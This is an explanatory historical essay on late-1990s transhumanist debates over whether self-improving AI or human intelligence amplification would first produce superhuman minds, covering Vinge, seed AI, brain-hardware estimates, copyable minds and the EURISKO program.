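# Late-1990s arguments that artificial intelligence would overtake human enhancement

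## Two routes to a mind smarter than human

In the late 1990s a small group of programmers, academics and enthusiasts argued by email about whether a human or a machine would be the first to have an intellect above the human range. Most of them were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to get past the limits of human biology. They had no example of either kind of mind to study, so they argued mainly about the obstacles to creating each. Some thought drugs, surgery and closer links with computers would improve the brain enough before anyone worked out how to program a mind from nothing. Others, above all a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think the machine would get there first.

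The order of arrival mattered because of an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine than humans could, and the better machine could do the same again. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The same reasoning applies to human enhancement, since a person with an enhanced mind might find the next enhancement. Either way, the first mind to surpass the human range would help make the later ones, so a great deal would depend on what that mind was like.

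### The Singularity and Vinge's four routes

The group called the arrival of such a mind the Singularity, a term they took from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper given at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) used it to mean the creation, by technology, of an intelligence greater than human, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The word had been used more loosely as early as 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. The word has since gained a narrower meaning as well. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, observed that people now often use it for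 the specific prediction that self-improving AI will change the world radically within a very short time. This narrower meaning assumes that AI will surpass human intelligence before enhanced humans do, which Vinge's definition leaves open.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might do so together with its users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself. Networks and interfaces seemed more mundane than AI, and Vinge called work on them intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought IA was very likely a much easier route than AI alone. "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved," he wrote, so engineers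 could build on a working mind without first having to find out what a mind is. In a sense IA had already begun, since Vinge reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

Most of the IA projects Vinge proposed keep the computer outside the skull. They include chess teams that pair a human with a program, software for group work, portable access to the network, and the Internet itself as a joint tool of people and machines. He was more cautious about wiring a computer into the brain. He thought a slow link was feasible, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require a huge web of electrodes placed very precisely, and he thought adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be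 far harder still. So when he judged IA the easier road, he was mainly talking about networks and interfaces. Transhumanists who took up the term broadened it. The Transhuman Page's *Intelligence Amplification*, on the website of the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, covers drugs, bionic implants, uploading, ways of managing information and traditional memory training. The later dispute was often about surgery and uploading, the areas in which Vinge had promised least.

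### Seed AI, uploading and nanotechnology

The machine route had at least an outline of a design, the seed AI, which is a program that starts below human level and is built to redesign itself. Its first changes may be small, but each improvement in its ability to redesign itself helps it make the next round of changes. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described it as "initially dumber than human" and expected this cycle to carry it past human ability. A seed needs only enough skill to improve its own program, whereas Good's machine had to surpass every person before the explosion could begin. The seed is therefore a much smaller thing to build, provided that so limited a program can keep finding improvements.

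Uploading means scanning a brain and running it as software. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by cutting the tissue into thin slices and feeding them to automated microscopes. The second is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron. The third is to run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If it worked, the original person's memory and personality would carry over. Uploading fits neither route cleanly. Sandberg's site could count it as amplification because it starts with a person, but the result is a program, which, unlike a person, can be sped up or run in several copies.

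Nanotechnology meant machines that would build things atom by atom, as Eric Drexler projected in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Nobody had made one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, at least without biology, while Bostrom held in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. For those who hoped to enhance people, tiny robots might take a brain apart finely enough to upload it. But in *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a seed AI built before that happened, and set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005.

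### The Extropians and their mailing list

Max More, a philosopher who had moved to California from Britain, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. The Institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list was perhaps more important, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The Observer (1995) called the Extropians "a science faction" of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Bostrom, himself a participant, later said the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly", though he thought the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. The archive survives with its dates, so readers can follow parts of the debate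 almost hour by hour. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post announcing a searchable copy, reproduces a list of notable members that includes Julian Assange and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

More was sceptical about the speed of progress and questioned whether an AI of human ability would lead to a superhuman one. Yudkowsky (1998) said in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* that this challenge provoked him to write a long text on how to design such a machine. The economist Robin Hanson organised the main formal exchange in the debate. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the list.

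Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg were among the thirteen. Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce earlier that year. Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden whom Bostrom calls a "walking encyclopedia". Hanson also invited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who did not comment. Others in the debate mainly cited Moravec as an authority or resented him as one. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate, from *Mind Children* (1988), that hardware would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.

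Two list members argued heatedly for enhancement. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost "until he can transcend himself". That July, in *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999), he defended having called the seed AI plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", since as he saw it the plan meant creating a superintelligence and hoping it would be kind. Paul Hughes, in *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, said he had always promoted IA instead of AI. He had the impression that he and his correspondent were in the minority, and asked why. He wrote that nothing else had alienated him so much from the official transhumanist movement, and he had little use for Moravec, Minsky and the other AI enthusiasts whom most people on the list admired.

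### Yudkowsky on both sides

Yudkowsky, the strongest advocate of the machine route, did not at first oppose enhancement. On 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced two web pages in a single message. In "Staring Into The Singularity", he tried to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) described the other page as a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with current technology, including step-by-step instructions for producing a person with unusual powers of creative design and causal analysis.

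Yudkowsky had neurosurgery in mind as the means of enhancement. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) mentions it in the subtitle, next to a rule about why evolution leaves few simple improvements to the brain. The paper describes the Singularity as "dependent upon" the coming neurohackers, people who would alter the brain's hardware. The surviving text is his revision of February 1999, so he kept that phrase even after declaring that he favored AI.

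During Hanson's debate, Hal Finney, another regular on the list, pointed out that the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from technology that joins human minds into one, rather than from AI. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, agreed, and added that Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" was about enhanced intelligence and "True Names" about links between brains and computers. Of Vinge's works, he said, only *A Fire Upon the Deep* had superintelligences that were purely AI. He attributed this to the needs of fiction, because enhancement takes off slowly enough to leave room for a plot. "In real life," he went on, "I expect the Singularity to occur due to AI." The surgical methods in his own guides needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy for full effect.

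Two days earlier, in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) had gone further and predicted that the first neurologically enhanced people would themselves turn to building AIs, because he thought designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one. Vinge believed nearly the opposite, that starting with a working brain saved the engineer most of the labour. Yudkowsky thought a few enhanced people might still write the last lines of code, "but we will not actually be the Singularity", where the "we" suggests that he counted himself among them.

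When Yudkowsky revised his surgical guide in February 1999, he kept the instructions and told readers that Algernon's Law was indispensable to anyone working on intelligence amplification. In 1996 he had treated enhancement as a way to reach the Singularity, but by 1999 he saw it as a way to help build artificial intelligence.

### Chronology

- **March 1993.** Vinge presented his paper on the Singularity, with its four routes.
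- **November 1996.** Yudkowsky announced "Staring Into The Singularity" and "Algernon's Law" together.
- **September 1998.** Hanson's open discussion of Vinge's idea began on the 6th. On the 7th Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he called about half complete, and an hour later, in *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (1998), a shorter companion to it that included a reply to More and Hanson.
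- **July–August 1999.** List members argued under the subject line "IA vs. AI".
- **January 2000.** Yudkowsky, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, addressed the Singularitarians, people who work to bring the Singularity about and do not merely expect it.
- **July 2000.** The Singularity Institute began, with seed AI as its project.
- **2001.** Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out how one might design an AI with benevolent goals.

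Sandberg, Yudkowsky and More were still debating the future of AI in January 2026, when they met online with the artist and transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's account of the meeting, *An extropian festival* (2026), reports that Yudkowsky, once an evangelist for superintelligence, now holds that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

### The case for machines

The argument that machines would come first rested mainly on four claims. Electronic hardware runs far faster than neurons, and anyone with a second computer can copy a finished program onto it. A program can read and rewrite its own code, whereas people cannot inspect or rewire their own neurons. Evolution has worked on the brain for so long that it has probably already made the simple improvements. And enhancement by neurosurgery is slow, because surgeons have to wait for a patient to grow up to learn the effects of an operation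 in infancy. Each claim can fail independently of the others. For instance, fast hardware is no use without an intelligent program to run on it.

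## Faster hardware and minds that can be copied

Neurons are slow compared with electronic processors. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wondered how far he could get if he suddenly gained the power to reprogram his own brain. He was doubtful, partly because he would have "no gigahertz processors, just a few hundred billion 200-hertz neurons". A 200-hertz neuron can take about 200 steps one after another in a second, while a one-gigahertz processor can take a billion. This rate, called serial speed, is five million times higher for the processor.

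A processor's steps are five million times faster than the brain's, but a machine wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, because each of its steps does far less. A processor might add two numbers in one step, while billions of neurons can each combine signals from thousands of others simultaneously. On the higher of the two main estimates described below, the brain performs 10^17 (a hundred thousand trillion) operations a second. A processor doing a billion operations a second would need more than three years to do what the brain does in one second, so an engineer would need a hundred million of them working in parallel to match it.

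The ratio is better evidence about limits. Someone who recognises a face in half a second has done it in about a hundred successive neural steps, since there is no time for more. A machine that did as much in each step as the brain does, but at electronic speed, would take less than half a second. *What about the Singularity?*, a page on the University of Michigan's computer science site, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers switch on a human-level AI that runs a million times faster than a person, then go home for a 72-hour weekend. By the time they came back, the AI would have had over 8,200 years to think and, according to the page, would more than likely have gone mad from boredom.

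The comparison still appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second, and allows for a thousand transistor operations per neural step. Even at one billion switches a second, the machine would then be ten thousand times faster.

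Language models fall far short of this. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why. A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token requires a long series of matrix multiplications, done in order. A large model might have about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each. When the hardware is used efficiently, each multiplication takes at least about 100 microseconds. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second. That is far faster than anyone can type but not very far from reading speed. In those 20 milliseconds, a gigahertz processor ticks 20 million times, while a neuron could fire four times.

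Customers can buy only a modest increase in speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Different chips or shorter chains of multiplication might be much faster, so the figure of 50 tokens a second reflects one way of building AI rather than a physical limit. Still, the speed of a component is evidently a poor guide to the speed of a mind made from it.

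### A doubling every two subjective years

In "Staring Into The Singularity" Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim about speed. He supposed that human designers double computing speed every two years, then replaced them with AIs that think at human speed and run on the computers they design. After two years, both the computers and the AIs are twice as fast. The next doubling takes the AIs two years of work as they experience it, but only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, and the essay continues the sequence with "three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity."

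The calendar times form a geometric series, in which each term is half the one before:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The tenth would take about 34 hours and the twenty-fifth less than four seconds.

The total assumes that each doubling takes the same two years of work, and later doublings could well be harder. If the work grows by a factor of r each time, each doubling takes r/2 times as much calendar time as the last, and the total is finite only if r is less than 2. If r is 1.5, the total is eight years. If r is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is only exponential.

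The argument also requires the rest of the work of making chips to speed up along with the designers. If every round included three months of manufacturing that could not be shortened, no doubling could take less than three months. Computing speed might still rise as much as sixteenfold in a year, but it would never become infinite. There was some evidence that design had slowed development. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reported that the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years at the start of the 1980s to less than nine months, as computers took over more of the design steps.

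Finally, the designers have to run on the hardware they improve. Human engineers use faster computers but don't run on them, and Yudkowsky later asked how much the computers help them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined Intel's engineers having to work with machines from 1998, and then with machines from 2018 in sealed boxes. He didn't claim to know what would happen to their output, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect the engineers with old machines to fall back to the 1998 rate of improvement. If he was right, most of what the engineers contributed didn't depend on the speed of their tools.

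The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He called it the "speed explosion", traced it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. A machine could get faster without having better ideas, and Chalmers stipulated that speed alone would not count as intelligence. He then combined the two explosions. If each generation of machines took two subjective years to build the next, and made it twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

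Chalmers acknowledged that the infinite version is physically impossible, if only because energy is finite. He still thought the argument gave some reason to expect speed and intelligence to go far past the human range, because human brains are unlikely to be close to the limits of what physics allows. He gave less weight to the forecasts that came with the argument. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay had predicted a Singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating from hardware trends. By 2010 the essay was labelled "obsolete", and Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the reasoning from hardware.

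### How much hardware a mind needs

All of this depends on having a human-level AI to begin with, so the advocates of machines wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough to run one. The trend in hardware favoured their side, because chip makers were improving computers for commercial reasons, whether or not anybody was working on AI, while the brain stayed as it was.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's capacity by counting signals. He took 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, a synapse being a connection through which one neuron signals to another. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second on average, and he supposed that each carries about five bits:

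10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations a second and regarded it as close to an upper limit, because the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from the noise.

Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that did something similar. He estimated that the retina detects a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. That is 10^14 instructions a second, a thousandth of Bostrom's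 rounded figure.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did work equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, so the estimate would fit if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. The check is weak because he had no independent way to measure that fraction.

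Bostrom used Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, to turn capacities into dates. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Moravec's figure was about six doublings away, and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. Bostrom's own figure was about seventeen doublings away, which meant 2015 or 2024 depending on the doubling time. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for machines of that power. Moravec expected a longer wait because he argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He estimated that the necessary hardware would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

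Because computing power was growing exponentially, a tenfold underestimate of the brain's capacity would have made Bostrom's date only three to five years too early. The harder question was whether anyone could estimate the hardware a human-level AI would need. Paul Hughes argued on the Extropians' list that nobody could, because nobody had built such an AI or worked out a design for one in theory. Yudkowsky replied in July 1999 that he had designed one himself, and that a programmer has to guess at the hardware before writing the software. His guess was also 10^17 operations a second. Hughes said the design was "computational and logical poetry" until somebody made it work.

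A year earlier Yudkowsky had been much less definite. In *Singularity Analysis* he thought that even a crude AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power, or that a good program might manage on a tenth of it. He saw an advantage in the higher requirement, because an AI that needed so much power due to a clumsy program would have a great deal to spare as soon as the program improved.

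The hardware arrived on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The missing breakthrough counts against the view that raw power was the main obstacle, which Bostrom had not quite held. He had hoped to get the software by copying the brain's basic principles, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about them by about 2012. One reason for optimism was an experiment in which researchers redirected visual signals to the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles hearing, and the tissue became sensitive to visual features. If the cortex learns its functions like this, a programmer might have to copy only a few learning rules and a rough initial structure.

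Chalmers concluded from the history of AI that software was the bigger bottleneck, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. In March 2008 Bostrom gave superintelligence a less than even chance of arriving by 2033. Moravec's forecast holds up somewhat better, since he never expected people to use the first sufficiently powerful machines for AI. Programs that can do the work of trained mathematicians did appear in the 2020s, but they run in company data centres rather than on $1,000 computers.

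Faster hardware will improve an existing program without further work by its programmers. Bostrom pointed out that a human-level AI moved to a computer twice as fast would think twice as fast. After several such moves it would be what he called a weak superintelligence, with roughly human abilities but much greater speed. Yudkowsky thought more computing could also make a mind cleverer, because brute-force search had made chess machines qualitatively better players. But a post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, observed that chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, which suggests that each doubling adds a fixed amount of skill. The rating scale understates the improvement, though, because every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily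 is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

Computing power has also grown in a way that doesn't fit Yudkowsky's series well. In August 2000 Bostrom noted that Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was then developing, would get its power from huge numbers of processors working in parallel rather than from dramatically faster ones. Adding processors is a very good way to run more minds, though it might not make any one mind think faster.

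### Copying a trained mind

Both people and machines need many examples to learn. Moravec described how Carnegie Mellon's speech program Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. A person needs years of exposure to speech. But a trained program can be copied, so each customer's copy is, as Moravec put it, "born" fully educated, while every child has to start from nothing. He imagined manufacturers training programs under careful supervision on factory computers a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, then copying the results into any number of cheaper machines.

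Bostrom applied the same idea to single skills. If one AI became outstanding in a field, others could immediately match it by loading its program or its table of connection strengths. Engineers might also combine the best parts of several AIs, depending on how standardised the parts were. He concluded that the achievements of artificial minds add up in a way that human achievements mostly do not.

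Surgical enhancement would be hard to replicate. Yudkowsky's methods had to begin in infancy, so a successful operation would produce one unusual adult after some twenty years. Producing a thousand such adults would take a thousand operations, and each person would have to grow up and learn mathematics or programming separately. Someone who wanted a thousand copies of an AI would have to pay for the computers to run them, which might be very expensive at first but would get cheaper every year.

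Speed and copying favour software minds over biological ones, but uploads would share these advantages, so they give no reason to prefer a mind that programmers wrote to one that started as a person. Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, treats AIs and uploads together. Sotala listed serial and parallel speed as advantages of hardware, and put copying under cooperation, alongside better communication and the transfer of skills. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* listed copying under software instead. It repeated the figure of 200 hertz for neurons and added some physical limits on brains that the arguments of the 1990s had mostly left out, including the slowness of nerve signals compared with electronic ones and the size of the skull.

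Anthropic has since tried copying on a large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two attempts to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check. In the first, a researcher and dozens of AI agents took 11 days. In the second, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 did it in 28.7 hours without a researcher to direct them. Every agent was a running copy of the same trained model, so they didn't have to be trained separately.

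The second team was about nine times faster, but extra copies explain only part of this. A factor of three came from writing a third as many tokens. The team had a newer model and a head start, since Anthropic gave it a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The other factor of three came from writing more tokens per hour, a modest gain for a team at least ten times the size.

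Copies of an agent start with the same training, but each then learns only what it sees or what the others pass on. In Anthropic's early attempts at the proof, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. When engineers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the team of 1,000, they gave each agent its own virtual machine, added a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, and put one agent in charge of the other 999. The hierarchy may have mattered, because Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

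### Work that thinking cannot hurry

A formal proof is an ideal job for fast, numerous minds because a computer can check each step as soon as an agent writes it. But most research also depends on slower events outside the computer, such as cells dividing and patients recovering or dying. If a project consists of six months of thinking and six months of experiments, a scientist who thinks a million times faster will still need six months for the experiments. Given enough laboratories, a thousand copies of that scientist could run experiments side by side, but they could not shorten any one experiment.

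There is now some evidence of where the delays occur. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed over 600 scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. As the computational work got easier, the bottlenecks moved to physical experiments and checking results. Scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent a lot of time verifying AI output. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and many of the study's researchers work for Google, which makes Gemini. The finding about bottlenecks is more convincing because it is less favourable to Gemini.

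Copying could make the backlog worse, since a thousand agents can propose experiments far faster than any laboratory can run them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) appears to anticipate this, calling how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

In the 1990s dispute, the same delays counted more heavily against enhancement. Improving a brain requires experiments on brains, which respond at the pace of biology. Improving an AI's hardware requires waiting for factories. But a programmer can test changes to an AI's software on the computer where it already runs, and a skilled enough AI could do the same.

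## A program that can read and rewrite itself

No AI of the 1990s could improve its own software as an engineer would. In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to design one that could learn to do so. The first version of the document was 210 kilobytes long, about the size of a short book.

Yudkowsky's design was for a seed AI. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a Foresight Institute notice for a later edition, he defined this as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out. Any program can easily open the file containing its code and change it, but understanding the code is harder because the AI has to know what each part does and what else will break if that part changes. A person who learns algebra changes the connections between their neurons, but can't look up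 those connections, edit one of them, or restore yesterday's version if the edit was a mistake.

### From tuning to redesign

In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that designing a new AI from scratch would probably take at least as much intelligence as the human designers had. He therefore expected the young seed AI to work on one module at a time and leave its own goals alone. At first, he expected it only to "optimize latent creative abilities to the point of usefulness".

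Optimizing means getting the same result with less computing. For example, a program that searches an unsorted list of words can sort the list once and then find words in a fraction of the time, which frees computing for other tasks. The next stage was to write new abilities, such as a module for reasoning about a subject the programmers had left out. Yudkowsky called these domain modules "domdules". The last stage was to redesign the architecture, which determines which modules exist and how they work together.

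Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would most likely get stuck on architecture. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that an AI that didn't understand architecture could "only optimize optimizers", while one that did could write new abilities or better AIs. Whether its progress would then run away is a separate question. He told the list he was guessing that the key was adding new domains, and guessing again that this required architectural design.

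In June 1999, when the seed AI was still only a design, a list member asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building it. He answered that he had been thinking about that a lot, but also had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running it and a programming community capable of coding it.

### A sense for code

People recognise a cube at a glance because the visual cortex picks out edges from patches of light and dark and assembles them into shapes. Humans have no equivalent for software. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter who has to produce a picture one pixel at a time. He wanted to give the seed AI the equivalent of a visual cortex for code, which he called a codic cortex.

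Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, explained the codic cortex, a sense for code, using a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads the program line by line, works out what each line does, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track and starts to reason about what the code is supposed to do, which may not be what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code and its larger features at once, up to the limits of its working memory. If a line used a memory address without checking that it was valid, the omission would stand out like an edge in a picture. He suggested building this sense by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, so that the results formed a kind of image of what the line did. The codic cortex would only perceive code, so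 the rest of the mind would have to decide what to write.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, thought engineers could add such a sense bit by bit. They might start with an AI that programmed much as people do, then give it software for modelling the parts of a program, an exact memory of how its tools behave, and the ability to consider more than five to seven things at once. Each addition would help somewhat. Brown expected the finished system to write machine code several orders of magnitude faster than people could, and expected that code to be too complex for them to understand.

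A critic writing in Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* found the analogy appealing but wrong. The critic argued that simple programs can do the bookkeeping in programming much faster than people can, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject, which takes general intelligence. The critic added that the average human doesn't know anything about how an AI works, so an AI of average human ability wouldn't either. To improve its own code significantly, it would have to do better than a large group of very clever specialists.

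The development of language models since then partly supports both sides. They became strong programmers by learning from enormous amounts of text and code, without anyone having to build a separate component for programming, which favours the critic. But they also became better than most people at programming while still making mistakes in other areas that few people would make. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI might not need general human ability to beat humans at programming.

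### Kasparov's judgement and Deep Blue's search

Yudkowsky used the term "AI Advantage" for the benefit of combining human-like thought with fast, exact algorithms. In his example, Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of chess positions, while Kasparov examined very few but understood them deeply. Yudkowsky imagined a single mind with both abilities. In the simpler version, Kasparov wonders how to get a queen to a certain square and "blinks out" for a fraction of a second while an algorithm examines a million moves. In the more integrated version, he never notices the search. Its results are already part of how he sees the board, and the dozen positions he considers are the most plausible ones five moves ahead.

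This was most of Yudkowsky's answer to More, who doubted that a human-level AI would lead straight to a superhuman one. He argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well above human level, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. Programming was the most important ability. An AI with a programmer's judgement could also watch large stretches of its own code as they ran, so it should be better at programming than the people who had created it.

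The same reasoning lowers the requirements for a useful seed. Yudkowsky thought an AI with only part of human consciousness might match a human's overall ability, with fast algorithms making up the difference. "Human-equivalent" could therefore describe either a machine that has everything a person has and more, which is superhuman by definition, or one that is worse than a person at some kinds of thinking and much better at others, which is not necessarily superhuman.

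The size of the advantage depends on how closely the two kinds of thinking can be joined. The simpler version of Kasparov needs little more than a fast connection to a chess program, and Vinge's teams of humans and computers already had a slow one. The integrated version needs a way to feed the results of a search into judgement itself. Yudkowsky described this, but nobody had built it. Today's language models mostly use the simpler method. For exact arithmetic, they can write a short program, run it and use the result.

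### Why a brain lacks the loop

Yudkowsky himself turned More's doubt into a stronger objection. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence. Perhaps that is a coincidence, but it might also be a barrier that any mind would run into. If so, AIs could be expected to stop there too. He admitted that his own Algernon's Law, with its appeal to the power of evolution, made this sound almost inevitable.

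Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence has never worked on its own design. Genes direct the growth of the brain, and a process in the neurons, which he called the "neural-level programmer", adjusts the wiring as a child develops. This process doesn't improve when the child learns to reason, and a brilliant neuroscientist has no more conscious control over it than anyone else. If there is a barrier, it may be a limit on what this process can do, which would be little evidence of what a human-level intelligence could do with the same job.

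In his exchange with Hanson that September, Yudkowsky described evolution improving humans as "A" being optimized by "B", and a seed AI as "C" being optimized by "C". He thought that even if people took over their own genetics, the process would be very different from a seed AI's. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected that people do improve themselves, through culture. Adults can choose to change what they teach the young, he argued, so a culture is as "self-enhancing" as anyone could want. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made people smarter and that smarter people had produced culture, but that intelligence had not in turn raised intelligence.

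Hanson's example is stronger than this reply suggests. Writing and mathematics let people solve problems they could not have solved before, including some about how to think. The critic of the codic cortex similarly pointed out that programmers have kept inventing better languages and algorithms, and saw no reason why learning new ideas should be a less effective way to improve than rearranging the brain. But culture has not changed the brain's basic wiring. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that the human level need not be a barrier for machines, though not that a machine able to change its wiring would know which changes to make.

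He had the same worry about reprogramming his own brain, and expected to "accidentally cripple" himself before he got very far. An AI would be in a better position because it could try the change on a copy first.

### EURISKO, the precedent

A program called EURISKO had already made some progress on improving itself. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it for about the next six years. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky ranked it above every other attempt at a seed AI and every other AI program.

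EURISKO grew out of an earlier program, AM, which explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to pieces of code that defined mathematical concepts. AM chose its changes using heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. Lenat and Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM seemed to be limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the new areas it reached. EURISKO was supposed to fix this. It stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so one heuristic could modify another.

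Lenat gave an example in *EURISKO* (1983). One of the program's rules was to generalise anything that had often been successful, so it tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" with an "or" in the test for when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version came up much more often but was not useful any more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them, and eventually kept one and a variant of another.

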